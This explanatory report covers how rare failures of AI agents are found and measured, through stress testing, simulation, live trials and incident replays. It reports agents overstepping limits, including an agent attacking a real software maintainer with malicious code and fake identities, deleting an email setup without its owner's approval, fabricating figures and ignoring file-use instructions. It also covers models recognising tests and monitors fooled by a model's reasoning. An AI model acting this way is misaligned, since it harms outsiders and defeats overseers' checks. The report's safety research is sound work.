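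The closest thing to a forecast for an agent comes from an experiment with simple mazes. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a program to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and scored each maze by how far the program fell short of the best possible result. About one maze in 700 contained many traps, so a test of 96 mazes usually included none of these. Their training method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to do well. When they also used past forecasts to correct the remaining bias, the error fell by a factor of 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training. These results show that the approach can work for a system that acts over several steps, but the mazes did not change while the program was in them, and the program did not interact with anyone else.

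#### A budget for risk

A developer can try to limit the damage an agent does during each run instead of forecasting how often it will fail. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's work as a series of dependent steps that share one risk budget. Before each action, the system generates several possible results, scores how harmful each would be and averages only the worst scores. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and has the agent try something else. After a few failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe reply.

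Suppose the budget is 20 and earlier steps have used 12, leaving 8. The next action has ten possible results, of which nine would use 1 and one would use 15. The average is 2.4, which would pass. The recommended setting counts only the worst result, so the system blocks the action. The same action might have passed at the start of the run, when the whole budget was available. A checker that judged each step separately would not account for the budget already used, and it would also miss a forbidden result that an agent reaches through a series of permitted actions.

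On a general benchmark of agent safety, the system raised a GPT-5.2 agent's score from 0.63 to 0.91, while the best of five rival systems reached 0.81. On a separate set of tasks, the agent was about as useful with the system as without it. Most of the other tests involved deliberate attacks, so they provide weaker evidence about accidents. When Pan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, safety fell most without the shared budget.

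The "tail" in this system is much less extreme than the others in this section. Ten samples can easily miss a result with a 20% chance of happening, and will almost never include one with a one-in-10,000 chance. Fixed rules and a language model assign the scores, so a danger that neither detects doesn't count against the budget. At PocketOS, the scorer would have had to identify a string of letters and digits as a reference to the live data. The system may well prevent many failures, but it doesn't estimate how many remain.

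#### When the draws are not independent

None of this work deals with failures that many copies of an agent share. Suppose testers correctly estimate that a fleet will have ten failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, the company can plan for about ten each day. If they all come from one cause that occurs once a year, the same average means 3,650 failures on one day and none on the other 364. A test of separate runs gives the same estimate in both cases. Waymo's blackout failures were much closer to the second case.

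An agent's surroundings also change after a test ends. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to score inputs during deployment and updating the forecast as new inputs arrive. This would help with gradual change and let a company see the worst scores rising before anything fails. It would give less warning of a software update or an outage that changes many inputs at once.

Failures caused by other agents' reactions may be the hardest to predict from tests, because the tests may include no near-failures to extrapolate from. A thousand tests of bordeebook's pricing program against rivals with fixed prices would have given no sign that its price could keep rising.

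## Can rare failures be found by searching for them in simulation?

Bordeebook could have searched for pricing failures in simulation before they happened. A tester could simulate rivals that each charge some fixed fraction of bordeebook's price, and keep whichever rival drives the price highest. Because bordeebook multiplies its rival's price by 1.270589, prices rise without end whenever the fraction is above about 79% (1 / 1.270589). Even a crude search would find such a rival within a few tries.

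A search like this produces examples of failure that engineers can replay to find the cause, but it would not show how often such rivals turn up on Amazon. A random sample of situations can support an estimate of how often a system fails. A search deliberately picks unusual situations, so its share of failed runs depends on how well the search finds failures as well as on how safe the system is. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting the runs, which an ordinary search does not do.

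The worst failure a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible failure. If the worst run found so far loses $10,000, another week of searching might find one that loses more.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a systematic search for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The method needs a simulator, a set of disturbances with known probabilities, and a measure of how close a run came to failure. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own turns and changes of speed and height, with probabilities taken from a model of US radar records. A failure was a near-collision, with two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

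The search repeats these steps:

1. Start an encounter and choose a disturbance for each simulated second.
2. Score the run when it ends.
3. Spend more of the later runs on the openings that have scored well, while still trying others.
4. After a set number of runs, return the one with the highest score.

If p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, the score is

Σ log p(xₜ) + R for a run that ends in a failure

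Σ log p(xₜ) − d for any other run

where R is a fixed bonus and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The distance lets the search learn from runs that didn't fail, much as a risk score does.

The first term favours likely disturbances. Suppose one near-collision requires ten moves that each have a 50% chance, and another requires a single move with a one-in-a-million chance. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first and −13.8 for the second, so the search scores the first higher. Without this term, the search might return a case where a pilot dives at the other aircraft at the last moment. Pilots hardly ever do this, and no warning system could prevent it.

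Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs each, and found near-collisions in 18. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. But 18% is far higher than the actual failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite a test of a later prototype on nearly six million simulated encounters, which put the probability of a near-collision at 0.017%, about a thousand times lower.

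The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some came from the way the warning systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so none got out of the way. No test with two aircraft could have shown this. The system's developers already knew about the problem, which suggests that the search finds real faults.

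A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

The method can also compare two systems by searching for runs where one fails and the other doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with the older system it was to replace, and 39 that happened only with the older one. ACAS X tended to warn later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A safer system can therefore have new weaknesses, and this search is a good way to look for them after an update. It might have caught the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release if the simulator included stopped school buses.

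*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. It used deep reinforcement learning to guide the search, which found failures that were more likely to occur and took less effort. The method still needed more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

### Generated driving scenes

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is meant to make simulated roads more varied and realistic. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings, so they are poor at simulating situations its cars have never encountered. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo then trained the model to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images.

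Engineers can change how the car drives in a scene, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. They can also describe a change of weather or a whole scene in words. Waymo produced its tornadoes and floods this way, along with a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as the car's sensors would record it.

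Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no figures for how many faults the scenes have exposed or how closely the cars' behaviour in them matches their behaviour on the road. A failure in a generated scene is useful because engineers can check whether the car or the simulation was at fault. A success is weaker evidence, because a model trained on video has learned what floods look like, but not necessarily how deep the water is or when a car would float.

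Events that nobody has imagined are harder to find in simulation, because someone normally has to request an event, such as a tornado. The generator may still add details that nobody requested, dashcam footage can contain things that no engineer would have thought of, and automatically varying a scene's layout can reveal that familiar things combine badly. These methods help find surprising combinations, but they help much less with causes outside the simulator. For example, a simulation of San Francisco's streets during a blackout would have missed the worst of Waymo's trouble unless it included the remote assistants and the queue of requests waiting for them.

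The search must also score the event as a failure. A simulated car park full of Waymos might well have reproduced the honking, but a search that scored only closeness to collision would have missed it, because the cars weren't hitting anything.

### Known and unknown hazards

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

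| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary situations that the vehicle handles | Dangers that the developer can test and reduce |
| Unknown | Situations that nobody has considered but that would cause no harm | Dangers that nobody has found yet |

The standard asks developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Searches and generated scenes can uncover unknown hazardous scenarios, but they can't show that none remain.

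One reason is that there are too many combinations to simulate. If a developer describes a street with 20 features, such as the weather and the type of junction, and each feature has five possible values, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. A computer that simulated 1,000 a second would need about 3,000 years to simulate them all. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, which is a sensible minimum, but they would miss most combinations of three or more. Some failures also depend on timing, as when a Waymo was following a police officer's directions and something blocked its view of the officer.

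Even testing all 95 trillion combinations would cover only the 20 features on the list. If the developer has forgotten that officers sometimes direct traffic, the results won't reveal the omission. A mathematical proof likewise covers only what engineers include in their model of the system. Lee and colleagues note that formal verification can prove that a failure never happens in such a model, but that engineers often have to simplify the model to make the proof possible.

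When applied to failures in a simulator, the Good-Turing estimate only gives the probability that the next simulated failure will be new. To learn about unseen situations on the road, the developer needs a sample from the road.

### One model testing another

Adaptive stress testing is harder to apply to agents built on language models. Nobody has data on what users might ask that is comparable to the radar records for aircraft, so it is hard to distinguish likely requests from unlikely ones. It is also harder to define how close an agent came to deleting a database than how close two aircraft came to colliding. The aircraft search could replay any run exactly, but a language model may respond differently when a run is repeated.

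Testers have therefore started to use language models to invent the situations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. The auditor starts from a short description of a scenario and makes up the results of any tools the other model tries to use. A third model then judges the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

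A fixed set of tests goes out of date as models improve or the tests leak into training data. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building Bloom, a companion to Petri that generates new tests for one chosen behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make conversations more realistic. Version 3 connects Petri to Bloom and lets testers adjust the auditor separately from the model under test. It came out in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

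Petri mostly looks for misconduct, such as deception or help with harmful requests, but the same setup could look for accidents. It produces examples of failures, and the share of conversations that go wrong depends on the scenarios and on how hard the auditor pushes the model. An auditor may also overlook the same problems as the model it tests.

Some accidents come from the software around the model. Yue's agent lost her instruction when its software condensed the session. A test in which an auditor only imitated that software would probably have missed the fault. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the model inside the coding software that people use. According to Meridian Labs, the software supplies its own instructions and tool definitions, while the auditor plays the human user. This partly addresses Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's complaint that testers assume a model's answers to short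 descriptions will carry over to an agent with tools.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Many tests of agents also use a language model to play the customer. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, works this way. Two studies published in 2026 replaced its simulated customers with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to work through the benchmark's 165 tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with these people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The team also scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

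Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shopping tasks, an agent running on the older GPT-4o, and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They also traced the cause of 45 failures with people and 45 with a simulated user. Both studies found marked differences:

| Measure | Study | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | Zhou and colleagues | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
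| Customer's messages that were short | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Customer's messages that were polite | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Failures caused by the user alone | Seshadri and colleagues | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Failures caused by the agent alone | Seshadri and colleagues | 24.5% | 48.9% |

A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. People leave things out, misunderstand and get annoyed, which causes many interaction failures. Running more conversations with a cooperative simulator won't make up for the absence of this behavior.

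Average success rates can hide differences between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks so that the agent's success rate averaged 50% with simulated users. It averaged 45% with US participants, but at each level of difficulty the two rates differed by 15 percentage points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 31% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of this gap is probably luck, because the difficulty levels were based on only five runs per task. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5).

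The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference from simulation was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated users would not see that its agent served some customers worse.

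Better instructions don't reliably fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. But when Seshadri and colleagues told a simulator to be less polite, the gap narrowed for the groups it had represented worst.

It also isn't always clear what counts as a failure. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people thought that 71% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The people aren't necessarily right, since a satisfied customer may not notice a wrong database entry. But a search guided by the benchmark's marks could collect many failures that no customer would recognise, and miss others that customers would complain about.

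Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. This is sensible, but a small set is unlikely to include the rarest kinds of customer.

In simulations with several agents, the other agents also need to behave realistically. The three-aircraft search was convincing partly because every simulated aircraft ran the real warning software. A company can similarly run copies of its own agent, but it usually has to guess how other companies' agents will behave.

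### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates another difference between simulation and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurement of it in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models which were tests, using the questions that worked best for each model. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

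The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model scored best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the difference between scores can come from how the transcripts are written. Every model rated transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those produced by other models, and Li and colleagues corrected for this only in part. They also measured what models can detect when asked, but an agent at work may never make that judgment unprompted.

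*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most.

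Awareness of being tested probably affects some failures more than others. A model may take more care over permissions if it thinks somebody is watching, or less if it thinks nothing is real. But recognising a test won't give an agent a skill it lacks, or stop its software from condensing a long session.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in tests designed to trick it into breaking its rules. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

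Developers try to reduce models' awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. When a test transcript was compared with a transcript of real use, it passed for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The models did not cheat on their coding tasks at a significantly different rate, so the less realistic tests may not have been badly misleading, at least about cheating.

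Another approach starts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional tests.

The method also estimates fairly well how often a model will misbehave. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. For coding agents, a second model has to imitate the tools, because repeating real actions could do damage. When OpenAI gave that model the original code, records of past tool use and read-only access to outside information, simulated runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

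However, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it usually tests only one reply. Targeted tests can create much rarer situations, but a rare situation may look staged even when it is real. GPT-5.2 misidentified about one in 20 real conversations as tests. If a model is less careful when it identifies a situation as a test with no real consequences, such misidentifications could themselves cause accidents.

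## What do live trials and incident reports reveal?

Some failures take days to develop. In a live trial in February 2026, researchers told an AI agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It replied repeatedly to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually told it to answer only unread mail. They needed several days to get this instruction right. A test with a single incoming message could easily have ended before the first repeat.

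The length of a live trial matters because, over weeks, an agent accumulates notes, files, scheduled jobs and promises to customers, any of which can cause trouble later. People also learn what the agent will agree to and tell their colleagues. They have more to gain from talking it into a discount when the goods are real. Testers can simulate these conditions once they know about them, but a live trial can include them without anyone planning it.

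### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) reported the email problem in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's email. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an owner responsible for it. The agents could run commands on their computers and edit their own standing instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary requests and tried to break them.

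In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash wiped the setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still on the mail provider's website. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

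Ash followed the common advice to ask for approval before doing something drastic. But it asked the person who wanted the email gone, not the owner, who would lose the use of the account. An approval rule therefore has to specify whose approval counts.

The consequences continued after the reset, so a test that ended there would have missed them. The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. People outside the lab then told the team that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

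Other failures began with requests that sounded harmless. Shapira and colleagues designed some of these requests to cause endless loops, but an owner could innocently make similar ones. When someone asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. But when asked to record the time of each check in a file and watch whether that file went out of date, it started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

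The agents also confused one another and sometimes themselves. In a conversation with Ash, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes. In another experiment, a researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for about an hour before stopping on their own, and in that time they designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents.

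People misread events too. Before these experiments, the agents' owner had shut Flux down because he mistakenly thought it was stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. A person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Under hostile probing, the agents obeyed most harmless-looking requests from strangers, and some disclosed private emails containing financial and medical details. But in addition to its 11 main case studies, the paper describes five attempts that failed. Agents recognised malicious instructions in a broadcast message, refused to help forge emails and resisted manipulation. In one case, agents warned each other about a suspicious request.

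The agents were often less independent than their owners wanted. They asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own, and their scheduled jobs often failed to run until a software upgrade on 10 February.

Shapira and colleagues chose cases that demonstrate kinds of failure, and did not try to estimate how often each occurs. One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. They also let several people use the same agent, against OpenClaw's security advice, so some of the failures may be much rarer in a recommended setup, though other owners will probably ignore that advice too.

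### Project Vend

Project Vend gave an agent a goal that is easier to measure, which was to make a profit without running out of money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

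Anthropic's first account, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a shopkeeper that was eager to please but bad at business. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It invented a payment account and told customers to send money there. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes at a loss after one employee's request started an office craze for them. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

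More than two weeks into the trial, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic could not establish the cause of this failure. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800 in about a month.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, better web search and stock records that showed what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer. Anthropic considered such procedures one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

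Anthropic had less success with another change, adding an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on much the same model as the shopkeeper and seems to have shared its tendency to please people.

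New kinds of requests kept arriving. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Results also depend on who the customers are. When Andon Labs and Anthropic installed a similar shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Reporters looking for a story presumably push harder than most shoppers, but a profitable month in one office is still weak evidence that the agent would make money in another.

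The second phase changed the model, tools, procedures and management within a few months, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Anthropic also couldn't rerun the same month with only the model changed, because Claudius's customers had spent months learning how to bargain with it.

### Replaying an incident

Researchers can sometimes rerun the record of a failure even when they can't repeat the event. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

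In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the test involved people who had never agreed to take part, and it continued over three days before a general security alert exposed it.

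Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 43 runs therefore provide less information than 43 independent trials would.

One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. It had referred to its targets as "personas", although iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it concluded that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real. If the mistake caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this as follows:

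1. They took the record of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and condensed it into a summary with the same compaction process as in the original test.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
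4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

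The additions changed the model's answers but not its behavior, so a simple mistake about the maintainer does not explain that behavior well. The explicit prohibition worked much better, though not reliably. AISI's original instructions did not tell agents to avoid using the internet this way, and these results suggest that doing so would have helped.

Another possible explanation is that the model suspected the replay was a simulation, which it was, and would have carried on whatever the summary contained. When questioned directly, it said that real people would be harmed, which is evidence against this explanation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often.

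Of the seven models included, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When it was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

The researchers also examined the models' justifications. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but human programmers who use such tools have these files too. Mythos 5 gave a larger number of clearly invalid arguments than any other model, and all the invalid arguments the team found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

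Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as "motivated reasoning" that favours finishing the task. Some of the imbalance may have arisen because the maintainer was in fact real, so reviewers were less likely to judge an argument for that conclusion clearly wrong. That wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 did worse than less capable models.

### Does the explanation apply more widely?

A replay explains a model's behavior in only one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated scenarios to look for the same behavior elsewhere. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, and the researchers recorded whether the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

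| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
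| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring.

Newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which makes their results less reassuring. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The later models may be better behaved, or better at spotting this kind of test, and the study can't separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. None of these percentages estimates how often the models would do such things in ordinary use.

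Anthropic has used replays to correct its own account of three other incidents. They happened in cybersecurity exercises where Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. On 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, and reported that the models seemed to have believed their targets were simulated. Replays gave a different explanation for each model:

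- Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When researchers added clues that it didn't, it attacked much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. In most replays it carried on, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

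Anthropic now thinks it made overly strong claims about what the models believed, based on what they wrote. The research model's case shows a general limit of incident reports. A single report describes only one of the things that might have happened, and the others could have been much better or worse.

### Searching old logs

Developers also keep records of agents' past work and can search them for failures that nobody noticed at the time, but it is hard to know which records to search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents but left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in those tests.

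It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million records for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is fairly strong evidence that the records contain few other incidents of that kind, provided Claude could recognise them.

A reviewer that reads an agent's explanation of its actions can adopt the agent's mistake. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

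OpenAI began publishing such findings under a formal procedure in September 2026. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple ones within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The first six cases included several that could arise in ordinary work:

- An agent that couldn't find earnings figures for a California county made them up.
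- Agents working together couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded a workbook to public websites, although their instructions told them to use only local files.
- Agents in training runs that were supposed to be separate used a shared software store as a message board. One read that others had found its task impossible and treated this as significant evidence.

The message board is a problem for testing as well as for security, because the agents' conclusions were no longer independent.

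*Fortune* counted 19 published cases by mid-October. The procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to release. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that outsiders reported some incidents before the company did, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki. Published cases are therefore useful for learning how agents fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

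### Flagged behaviour and confirmed harm

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as bypassing restrictions, setting up message boards or trying to avoid monitoring. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said that most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

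The figure mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests, some of which were designed to provoke misconduct. The companies also run models in at least hundreds of thousands of tests. If a developer ran two million tests and flagged 1%, it would have 20,000 episodes to examine even if none had affected anybody. For comparison, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the tasks were impossible without escaping.

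It helps to keep what reviewers counted separate from the effects they could confirm:

| Source | What it counted | Known effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | Agents contacted and tried to deceive real people; no resulting harm found |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, involving seven runs | Agents broke into real systems; one set of runs copied user data and deleted records |
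| Mills | Tens of thousands of flagged episodes | Most not known to have caused harm |

Some harm is well established. Mills reports that OpenAI agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models gained access to limited private data at the software company Hugging Face. Incidents not known to have caused harm may still have done so, because a person whose data an agent copied may never find out.

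A flagged episode can be valuable evidence even if it caused no harm, as a near-collision is in aviation. If an agent searches for passwords and finds none, the search is still some evidence of what it would do if it found them. But counting such episodes together with actual harms, such as injuries or deleted databases, would make both harder to interpret.

### What a missing denominator hides

Public incident databases have a different weakness. Volunteers and researchers fill them largely from news reports, as they did the two collections behind the 695 incidents described earlier, and no company has to submit anything. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

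reports = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures reported

The number of incident reports doesn't show how the failure rate changed unless we also know how use and reporting changed. Suppose a database receives 100 reports about agents in one year and 200 in the next. If people used agents four times as much and the share of failures reported stayed the same, the failure rate halved. If use stayed the same but greater interest from journalists doubled the share reported, the failure rate didn't change. If neither use nor reporting changed, the failure rate doubled.

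A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Without knowing the amount of use, nobody can tell from incident reports whether agents are becoming safer or whether one product is safer than another. A popular product may have many reported incidents simply because many people use it.

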